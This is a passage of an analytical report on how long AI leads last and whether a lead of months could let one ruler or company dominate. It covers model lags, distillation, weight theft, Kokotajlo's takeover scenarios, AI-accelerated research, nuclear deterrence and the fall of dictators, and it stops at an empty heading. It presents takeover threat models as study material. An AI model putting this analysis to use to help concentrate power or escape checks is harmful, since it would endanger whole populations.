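Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for how hard each one is. On this index, open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by four months on average. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule counts a near-tie as catching up. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months. The choice of rule changes the estimate by two months, more than the apparent increase from three months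 to four.

The newest figure is Raschka's, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. That is fairly typical of leading open-weight models, most of which were two to six months behind when released. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

For a ruler who must protect drones from hacking, a lead in AI hacking ability matters more than a lead in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading models.

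Several organisations also tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on 70 short hacking tasks and on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested hacking and general ability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

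| Test of GLM-5.2 | Earlier American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

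The same model is three to seven months behind, depending on the test. The result from the simulated network is probably the most relevant to an attack on a ruler's drones, because such an attack would also take many steps. But AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed by summer 2026. But AISI warns that this is weak evidence about whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

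### The United States and China

The gap between the United States and China is different from the gap between closed and open models. The two are easy to confuse because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, but Amazon publishes weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs private. If a Chinese company caught up with Anthropic and kept its weights private, the American lead would end, but a dictator in another country couldn't download the model.

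According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. scaling01 trusts the Epoch index more because the Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to short programming and agent tasks.

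Raschka's result gives the newest estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so on 3 December 2026 the best publicly available Chinese model was at most 93 days behind on the index Raschka used. The gap might have been smaller if a closed Chinese model was better.

Forecasts are less reliable. scaling01 extended the trends and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. But scaling01 also rates Mythos Preview about equal to Claude Fable 5, and on Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026, is better than Fable 5. By that measure, Chinese models caught up in six and a half months. Artificial Analysis's scores tend to favour Chinese models, so this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong on the index it used, but it does suggest that such forecasts are uncertain. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's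 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months.

### Why public scores understate the lead

Developers can practise for public tests, and trailing developers seem to do so more than leading ones. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. Some of the difference may come from the testing, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI has also had access to one of the private tests, which could make closed models look better than they are. Even so, the true gap is probably larger than the public scores suggest.

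Tests that developers haven't prepared for can give surprising results. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

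Companies also use their models before releasing them. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable, 105 days later. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release. The lag would be 280 days, or about nine months, if counted from the day Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview. This correction is rough, because the February version may have been weaker and Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it. But American companies test their models for longer before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the real gap.

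For one-person rule, the lead that matters includes unreleased models, because someone who seized an AI company, or the country it was in, would get those too. Foreign governments relying on public benchmark scores could easily underestimate what that person had.

Two countries with equally good models may have very different amounts of computing power to run them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, and it would keep that advantage even if its rival's models caught up.

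### How followers catch up

Companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power are, surprisingly, only months behind. Either they invent better methods or they learn from the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that they invent more, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. So they probably keep up mainly by learning from the leaders, and a ruler who wanted to keep a lead would have to stop them from doing so.

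Competitors can learn most easily by reading what the leaders publish. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models of their own within months. A government could ban publication, but competitors could still learn what is possible from any product on sale. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

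A ruler could also impose secrecy only at home. An American ruler who silenced American researchers could still read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, at least until China silenced its researchers too, but couldn't stop foreign companies from publishing models for others to use. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

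Open models are the main reason a dictator with no AI industry can lag by as little as three months, but companies might stop releasing them. Meta, which once championed open models, has moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If every leading company kept its weights private, such a dictator would have to buy access, steal a model or use an old one.

#### Training on a rival's outputs

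A follower can also put millions of questions to a leader's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation best explains how followers keep up, and guesses that it lets them reach similar ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it. Smaller copies perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. But someone who wants only a few narrow abilities can save much more computing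 power by copying only those. A ruler who wanted AI for surveillance, for example, might not need the rest.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other things. American companies restrict what their models will do for hackers, so a rival would have fewer good answers to train on. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

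In the second half of 2026, American companies and security agencies tried to stop distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column by the Chinese writer 佘 (2026), says that Chinese companies then released no flagship models for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close to the frontier. 佘 argues that this refutes the idea that Chinese progress is all copying. The launch does count against the strongest version of that idea, but Moonshot could have been training on answers it had collected from American models before the crackdown. The next generation of models should show the crackdown's effect more clearly.

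A government could stop distillation more completely by forbidding its companies to sell AI abroad, but they would lose considerable revenue. It would also have to stop people at home from passing the AI's answers abroad.

#### Theft and staff

Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag, at least for that model. The weights are a file, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and wouldn't necessarily learn how to build the next one. But a spy service that could steal every new model would never fall far behind.

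A determined state could protect its model weights from theft fairly well. It could keep them in a few guarded data centres, disconnected from the internet, and let very few people near them. One-person rule might help, because a ruler who had replaced most researchers with AI would have fewer people who could become spies. The remaining danger would be foreign hackers with AI nearly as good as the ruler's.

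Researchers also carry what they know from one employer to another, but they move both to and from the leading companies, so this doesn't necessarily help the followers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, while the large American companies attract researchers from universities and from abroad. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A dictator in Washington could confiscate passports to stop researchers from leaving, but foreigners would then be much less keen to come, and they are one of the reasons the United States leads. Losing them would matter less once AI did most of the research.

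#### Chips

Chips are probably the easiest thing for a state to withhold, since they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. American export controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI thinks these controls and China's weaker chip industry make the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years from April 2026. Chinese companies can get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries, and China may eventually make its own.

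An American ruler could not tighten the controls alone. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using ASML's machines, and both suppliers might be unwilling to cooperate with a usurper.

Even if a ruler closed all of these channels, foreign researchers could still make their own discoveries, so followers would slow down but not stop. The lead would then depend mainly on who had more computing power and who made better use of AI in research. Epoch AI expects the use of AI in research to matter more in the next few years, because the leader can run more copies of the best AI and use them to improve it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also train directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that is hard to copy.

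### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years, several times longer than any recent lead in AI. It was also far more secretive than AI developers are today. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act stopped it from sharing bomb designs even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

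Knowledge of how to build the bomb spread anyway. A few days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how it had made the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But the Soviets still needed years to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. In AI, the closest equivalent to this physical constraint is the supply of advanced chips.

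American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. A ruler relying on a forecast of when rivals will catch up in AI could be just as wrong.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead shorter or longer. Rivals can rent access to a leading AI model for twenty dollars a month and use its answers to build another, which nobody could do with a bomb. A stolen model also works immediately on any suitable chips the thief already has, whereas Fuchs's information was useless without plutonium. These differences suggest that a monopoly on AI would be shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader could use it to widen its lead, whereas a bomb doesn't help design better bombs.

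AI differs from the bomb most importantly in what counts as catching up. In 1949 the Soviet Union reached the level the United States had reached in 1945, which ended the American monopoly even though the Americans had many more bombs. A country that reached the AI level of four years earlier would have very little that could compete with the most advanced systems. Matching an old level is enough only for tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as controlling an unarmed crowd. The bomb is quite a good comparison for those tasks, because each country that reaches the required level keeps the ability permanently.

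A secret AI model is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test within days. If a country caught up in AI without announcing it, the leading country might still believe it had a monopoly.

### Spending a lead

A leader can deliberately give up some of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI reliably do what its developers intend). Six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured three days later. The delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues. It shortens the United States' lead even less if OpenAI or Google moves ahead in the meantime.

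Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. While the pause lasts, public scores will show less of Anthropic's lead, though the pause doesn't shorten the lead itself.

A sole ruler would have a strong reason to spend time in the same way, because checking that each new system is loyal might take months. A ruler with a long lead over foreign rivals could wait for the results, but one whose rivals were a few weeks behind, or already ahead, might not be able to.

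## Whether a lead of months can be decisive

Leads in AI now last only months, and no country has conquered another because its technology was three months newer. But a lead of months might be enough to dominate the world if AI progress became so fast that the leader made decades' worth of it in that time.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could dominate even in a soft takeoff, where advanced AI arrives gradually. Many people had thought this impossible because rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted the soft takeoff described by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected the arrival of advanced AI to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

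Kokotajlo estimates that in the industrial age a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. No great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others, so they kept one another in check.

If progress is faster, the same amount of it takes less time:

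needed lead = 30 years / speed-up

At ten times the speed, the leader needs three years. At a hundred times, it needs 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

Kokotajlo thought a company could hold such a lead because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times faster. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is harder to keep secret than one AI project. He also thought investors or a government could support the project for about five years, so the project would not have to sell its discoveries. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, if Christiano's picture was right.

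One of his illustrations overstates the leader's advantage. He equates a lead that has narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to reach his own threshold.

The threshold is also a guess, and better weapons don't always let a country control another people. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. He argues that even an enormous technological gap may not let one side impose its will by morally acceptable means. But India could occupy the island in a day if it were willing to kill the islanders, so a tyrant with no scruples might need a smaller lead than a democracy would.

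### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that his argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas, meaning the number of discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks.

The 2019 argument works if every project keeps all its ideas secret. The projects are then like two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a ramp to a motorway. A car that enters the ramp three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between the cars grows as both speed up. Similarly, a project that starts three years ahead stays three years ahead, but as progress speeds up, those three years come to contain much more of it.

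But suppose only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research, and the other 90% from discoveries everyone can use. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the second car soon needs far less than three seconds to cover it.

If a follower gains 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, the lead is three years. If shared discoveries then raise the follower's pace to 100 ideas a year while the leader's private research widens the gap to 60 ideas, the lead shrinks to 0.6 years, or about seven months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a gap of 300 ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

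One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that this might make a better model. In the example, 30 years of progress at the old pace is 300 ideas, so the leader needs a gap of about 300 ideas however fast everyone is moving. Faster progress therefore helps only if the leader keeps enough of it to itself.

Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He still thought leaks would speed up less than technology, but he no longer knew whether that difference would be enough to preserve the lead.

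Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up, but did not think a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined a company taking over the American government from within rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and some trickery, all aided by technology.

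These two views are compatible. A person who had taken over the leading AI country would have the resources that Christiano thought necessary, and could also merge the country's AI companies and forbid them to publish. More of the world's AI progress would then happen in secret under one ruler, and Kokotajlo's original argument works under that condition.

### What a lag of months means at different speeds

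METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the length models could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

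If task length doubles every D months, a follower L months behind can complete tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 64 |
| 12 months | 10 | 102 | 4,096 |

At the present pace of progress, when the leader's AI can complete 27-hour tasks, the AI of a follower six months behind can complete tasks of about eight and a half hours. If task length doubled every month, the same follower's AI would be limited to tasks of about 25 minutes.

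The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With that range, the leader's task lengths would be about 2.9 to 3.6 times those of a follower six months behind. The task lengths themselves are less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would affect the leader and the follower alike, so the ratio between them would stay about the same.

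The ratio is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

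Above all, we can calculate how quickly a fixed lag could grow in importance, but not when a lead becomes decisive, because task length doesn't measure military power. If a country's AI can complete software tasks 64 times as long as its rival's can, the country doesn't necessarily have more missiles, and its AI may still be unable to get into an isolated network. But an AI that can complete tasks only 1.8 times as long might find a flaw that lets the country shut down an enemy's air defences.

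### Whether followers could copy fast enough

A lag stays fixed only if followers can't shorten it by copying. Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in 2025, in the discussion after Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

Kokotajlo imagined a country whose AI made technological progress 100 times faster than normal. Foreign engineers could still buy its products and take them apart, but learning to copy them would take about as long as it does now, and by then the products would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI had replaced the human researchers.

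Davidson asked why AI should speed up inventing more than copying, since copying is like inventing with extra clues. If AI made designers 100 times faster, he argued, it should do the same for people who take products apart to copy them. The two turned out to have different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of people without superintelligent AI, while Davidson was thinking of German firms that could use Chinese AI a few months behind the frontier or rent the American AI.

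Kokotajlo doubted that the Chinese AI would be good enough. In the *AI 2027* scenario, when the leader is improving its algorithms 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that in an explosion of that speed, six months would mean about a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms. This might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times faster. He agreed that Germany could plausibly be too slow to catch up if it had only Chinese AI to help it.

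They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. Davidson expects the software explosion to slow down once AI approaches the limits of what better software can achieve. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if building new industry took many more years, they would still have time to compete. Kokotajlo expects AI to start transforming industry before the software explosion ends. By the time a follower closed the six-month gap, the leader might have more than half of the world's useful industry and be able to cut the follower off.

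Kokotajlo added that a leader with six months to spare would probably use some of that time to slow its rivals. Davidson thought this might be Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because a company that could sabotage everyone else for years would have a massive advantage. Foreign firms couldn't then refuse its terms and wait for a competitor.

Nobody has measured the quantities they disagreed about. Kokotajlo called the industrial part of *AI 2027* an extremely unconfident best guess. He also withdrew an example in which Israel led the United States by six months, because the Americans' much greater computing power would let them catch up quickly. A ruler with a lead in time would therefore also need more computing power than any rival, or at least not much less.

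His 2025 position is consistent with his earlier correction if most progress happens inside one project. The strong wind in his comparison stands for discoveries that everyone shares, and an intelligence explosion in a closed data centre would produce few of those. If several companies went through it together and sold access to their systems, copying would be much easier.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

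The best evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

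According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress is about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's models may have been better in the earlier period than their recorded scores suggest, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

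Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts also show a leading company withholding ideas that might speed up its rivals, as Kokotajlo's argument requires.

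METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on about one year of faster progress, so it is more a reason for concern than a forecast.

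By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized to the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly Google released them (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company had launched four versions in five weeks. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run without people.

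Both statements could be true. AI might do a growing share of the research while new ideas become harder to find, leaving progress steady. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares measured progress with an earlier trend, whereas an interview gives one executive's view of the causes. But three of the four versions came out after the first launch, so the report may not reflect a more recent change.

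The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires more judgement. Its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An intelligence explosion might need AI with this kind of judgement, since researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running.

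This evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research at one or more leading companies, perhaps by a factor of two. Kokotajlo's argument that a lead of months can be decisive requires a much larger and broader speedup, with technology in general advancing 10 to 100 times faster.

### Factories and testing

Even if AI research became 100 times faster, the leader would still have to make weapons. By the same formula, if factories and robots can double their number every month, a six-month head start gives the leader 64 times as much industry as an otherwise equal follower. If doubling takes a year, the leader has only about 1.4 times as much, so an enormous lead in software might bring only a modest military advantage.

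The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AI had a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build factories, organise production and make thousands of small decisions about how the armed forces should use the drones. These decisions would take time however intelligent the AI was, because people in different organisations have different goals and information.

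One-person rule would remove part of this obstacle. A ruler with obedient AI in every ministry and factory wouldn't have to settle disputes between generals and contractors. But pouring concrete, making chips and testing engines would still take time. So would weapons trials, which would be needed even if AI could redesign a weapon overnight, because a new weapon may fail in ways that a simulation missed.

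The leader could save time by using weapons it already had. New software can make existing drones fly better or help submarines find their targets, and a military could install it within days. This favours a ruler who already commands a large, modern force over one who has only a data centre.

Kokotajlo also suggested that superintelligent AI might be able to avoid ordinary factories. It might use thousands of rented laboratories to develop, in less than three months, microscopic machines that could build other things. He put the chance that this is possible between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. That is high enough to matter to a government planning its defence, but the approach would probably not work for a ruler who relied on it.

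### Nuclear retaliation

A ruler who overcame these delays would still face countries with nuclear weapons. Before these weapons existed, a country could not destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its forces, so the side with more soldiers and factories usually had the advantage. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even if it loses on the battlefield. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival cares a great deal about the outcome, and the weaker side can win the auction if it cares more than the stronger side does.

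The AI's owner could escape this only by using the AI to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could use them, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. AI could help combine data from many sensors, but thousands of pieces of equipment would also have to work as intended. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps to succeed and each were 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. If each were 99.99% reliable, all of them would work about 90% of the time, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of retaliation.

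The attacker also couldn't know these percentages in advance, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent. Fearon argues that even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by adding decoys or placing its weapons at random.

Hacking the opponent's command system wouldn't require finding every submarine, but Fearon expects the effects to be temporary. The attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control. Nuclear states already isolate much of their command equipment from outside networks, and they would have reason to isolate it more thoroughly as the threat from AI grew.

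Missile defence would not stop other ways of delivering a nuclear bomb. A threatened country could smuggle small devices into the attacker's territory or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His argument also depends on the defender having already taken precautions. Digging new shelters or developing a new torpedo takes years, so a country that waited until a rival pulled ahead might not finish in time. But the largest nuclear powers already have submarines and mobile launchers, and a ruler with a lead of a few months would have to defeat those without a trial run. Their survival is less certain over decades, against a ruler with a much larger lead.

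A sole ruler might worry less than an elected leader about losing cities. One who no longer needed the population's work or loyalty could even regard millions of deaths as acceptable. But the ruler's power would still depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, and even a small surviving nuclear arsenal could destroy them.

This protection covers only countries with nuclear weapons and the allies they would risk nuclear war to defend. A ruler who could not safely attack Russia or China might still use better drones and cyberweapons to dominate countries that neither would fight for.

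## Whether foreign governments would act or come to terms

Foreign governments that are safe from a ruler's weapons may leave the ruler alone. They can act as an outside check only if they are willing to take risks for people in another country or see the ruler as a danger to themselves. History suggests that foreign governments rarely remove dictators. Most dictators who lost power by force lost it to members of their own regimes.

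### How dictators have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders fell between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left office through an established procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of the remaining 316 leaders lost office.

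| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "insiders" to mean the dictator's inner circle, the government, and the army and police. He calls any forced removal by these people a coup, even if no soldiers took part. Coups remain the most common cause of removal when he leaves out dictators who lasted less than a year.

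The Archigos dataset covers a longer period than Svolik's and includes democratic leaders. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, counts 577 irregular removals between 1875 and 2004, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations. Foreign states directly deposed another 72 leaders, for example by invading. That is about 11% of all forced removals, twice the share in Svolik's data. The two world wars probably explain much of the difference, since Svolik's data begin in 1946.

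The Archigos dataset understates foreign influence by counting a coup as domestic if local soldiers carried it out, even when a foreign government organised it. It counts the overthrow of Mossadeq in Iran and Allende in Chile this way. A more detailed breakdown, for leaders who lost office after 1918, records foreign support for 21 of 387 removals by protesters, rebels, soldiers or officials. Rebels had foreign support in 11 of 54 cases, and soldiers in four of 260.

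### What remains if machines replace the insiders

A ruler whose AI does the work of generals and police chiefs no longer has to fear them. Without the 205 coups in Svolik's data, foreign intervention would account for 16 of the remaining 98 removals, or about a sixth. This share is larger only because coups, the most common cause of removal, are left out. It doesn't mean that foreign governments would intervene more often.

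Suppose that each year insiders have a 4% chance of removing a dictator and foreign states have a 0.3% chance, roughly the ratio in Svolik's data. If there are no other dangers, the dictator has about a 17% chance of lasting 40 years. Without the danger from insiders, that chance rises to about 89%. The chance that a foreign state removes the dictator within those 40 years also rises, from about 6% to 11%, but only because the dictator stays in power longer. The yearly risks are invented, so only the direction of these changes means much.

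AI could also make popular uprisings less dangerous to a ruler, because they often succeed when soldiers stop obeying. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest. The crowd turned against him, and he ordered the security forces to disperse it. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. If he had been able to use machines that followed his orders, he might have stayed in power.

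Some past dictators had already become so powerful that their allies could no longer credibly threaten them. Svolik calls them "established autocrats" and gives Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qaddafi and Fidel Castro as examples. Stalin died of a stroke, and Castro retired after about half a century in power. An American-led invasion brought down Saddam, and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi with help from NATO aircraft. Foreign force therefore helped remove two of the four. Four well-known rulers are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that foreign enemies matter relatively more to a ruler who has no rivals at home.

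### How foreign governments have removed rulers

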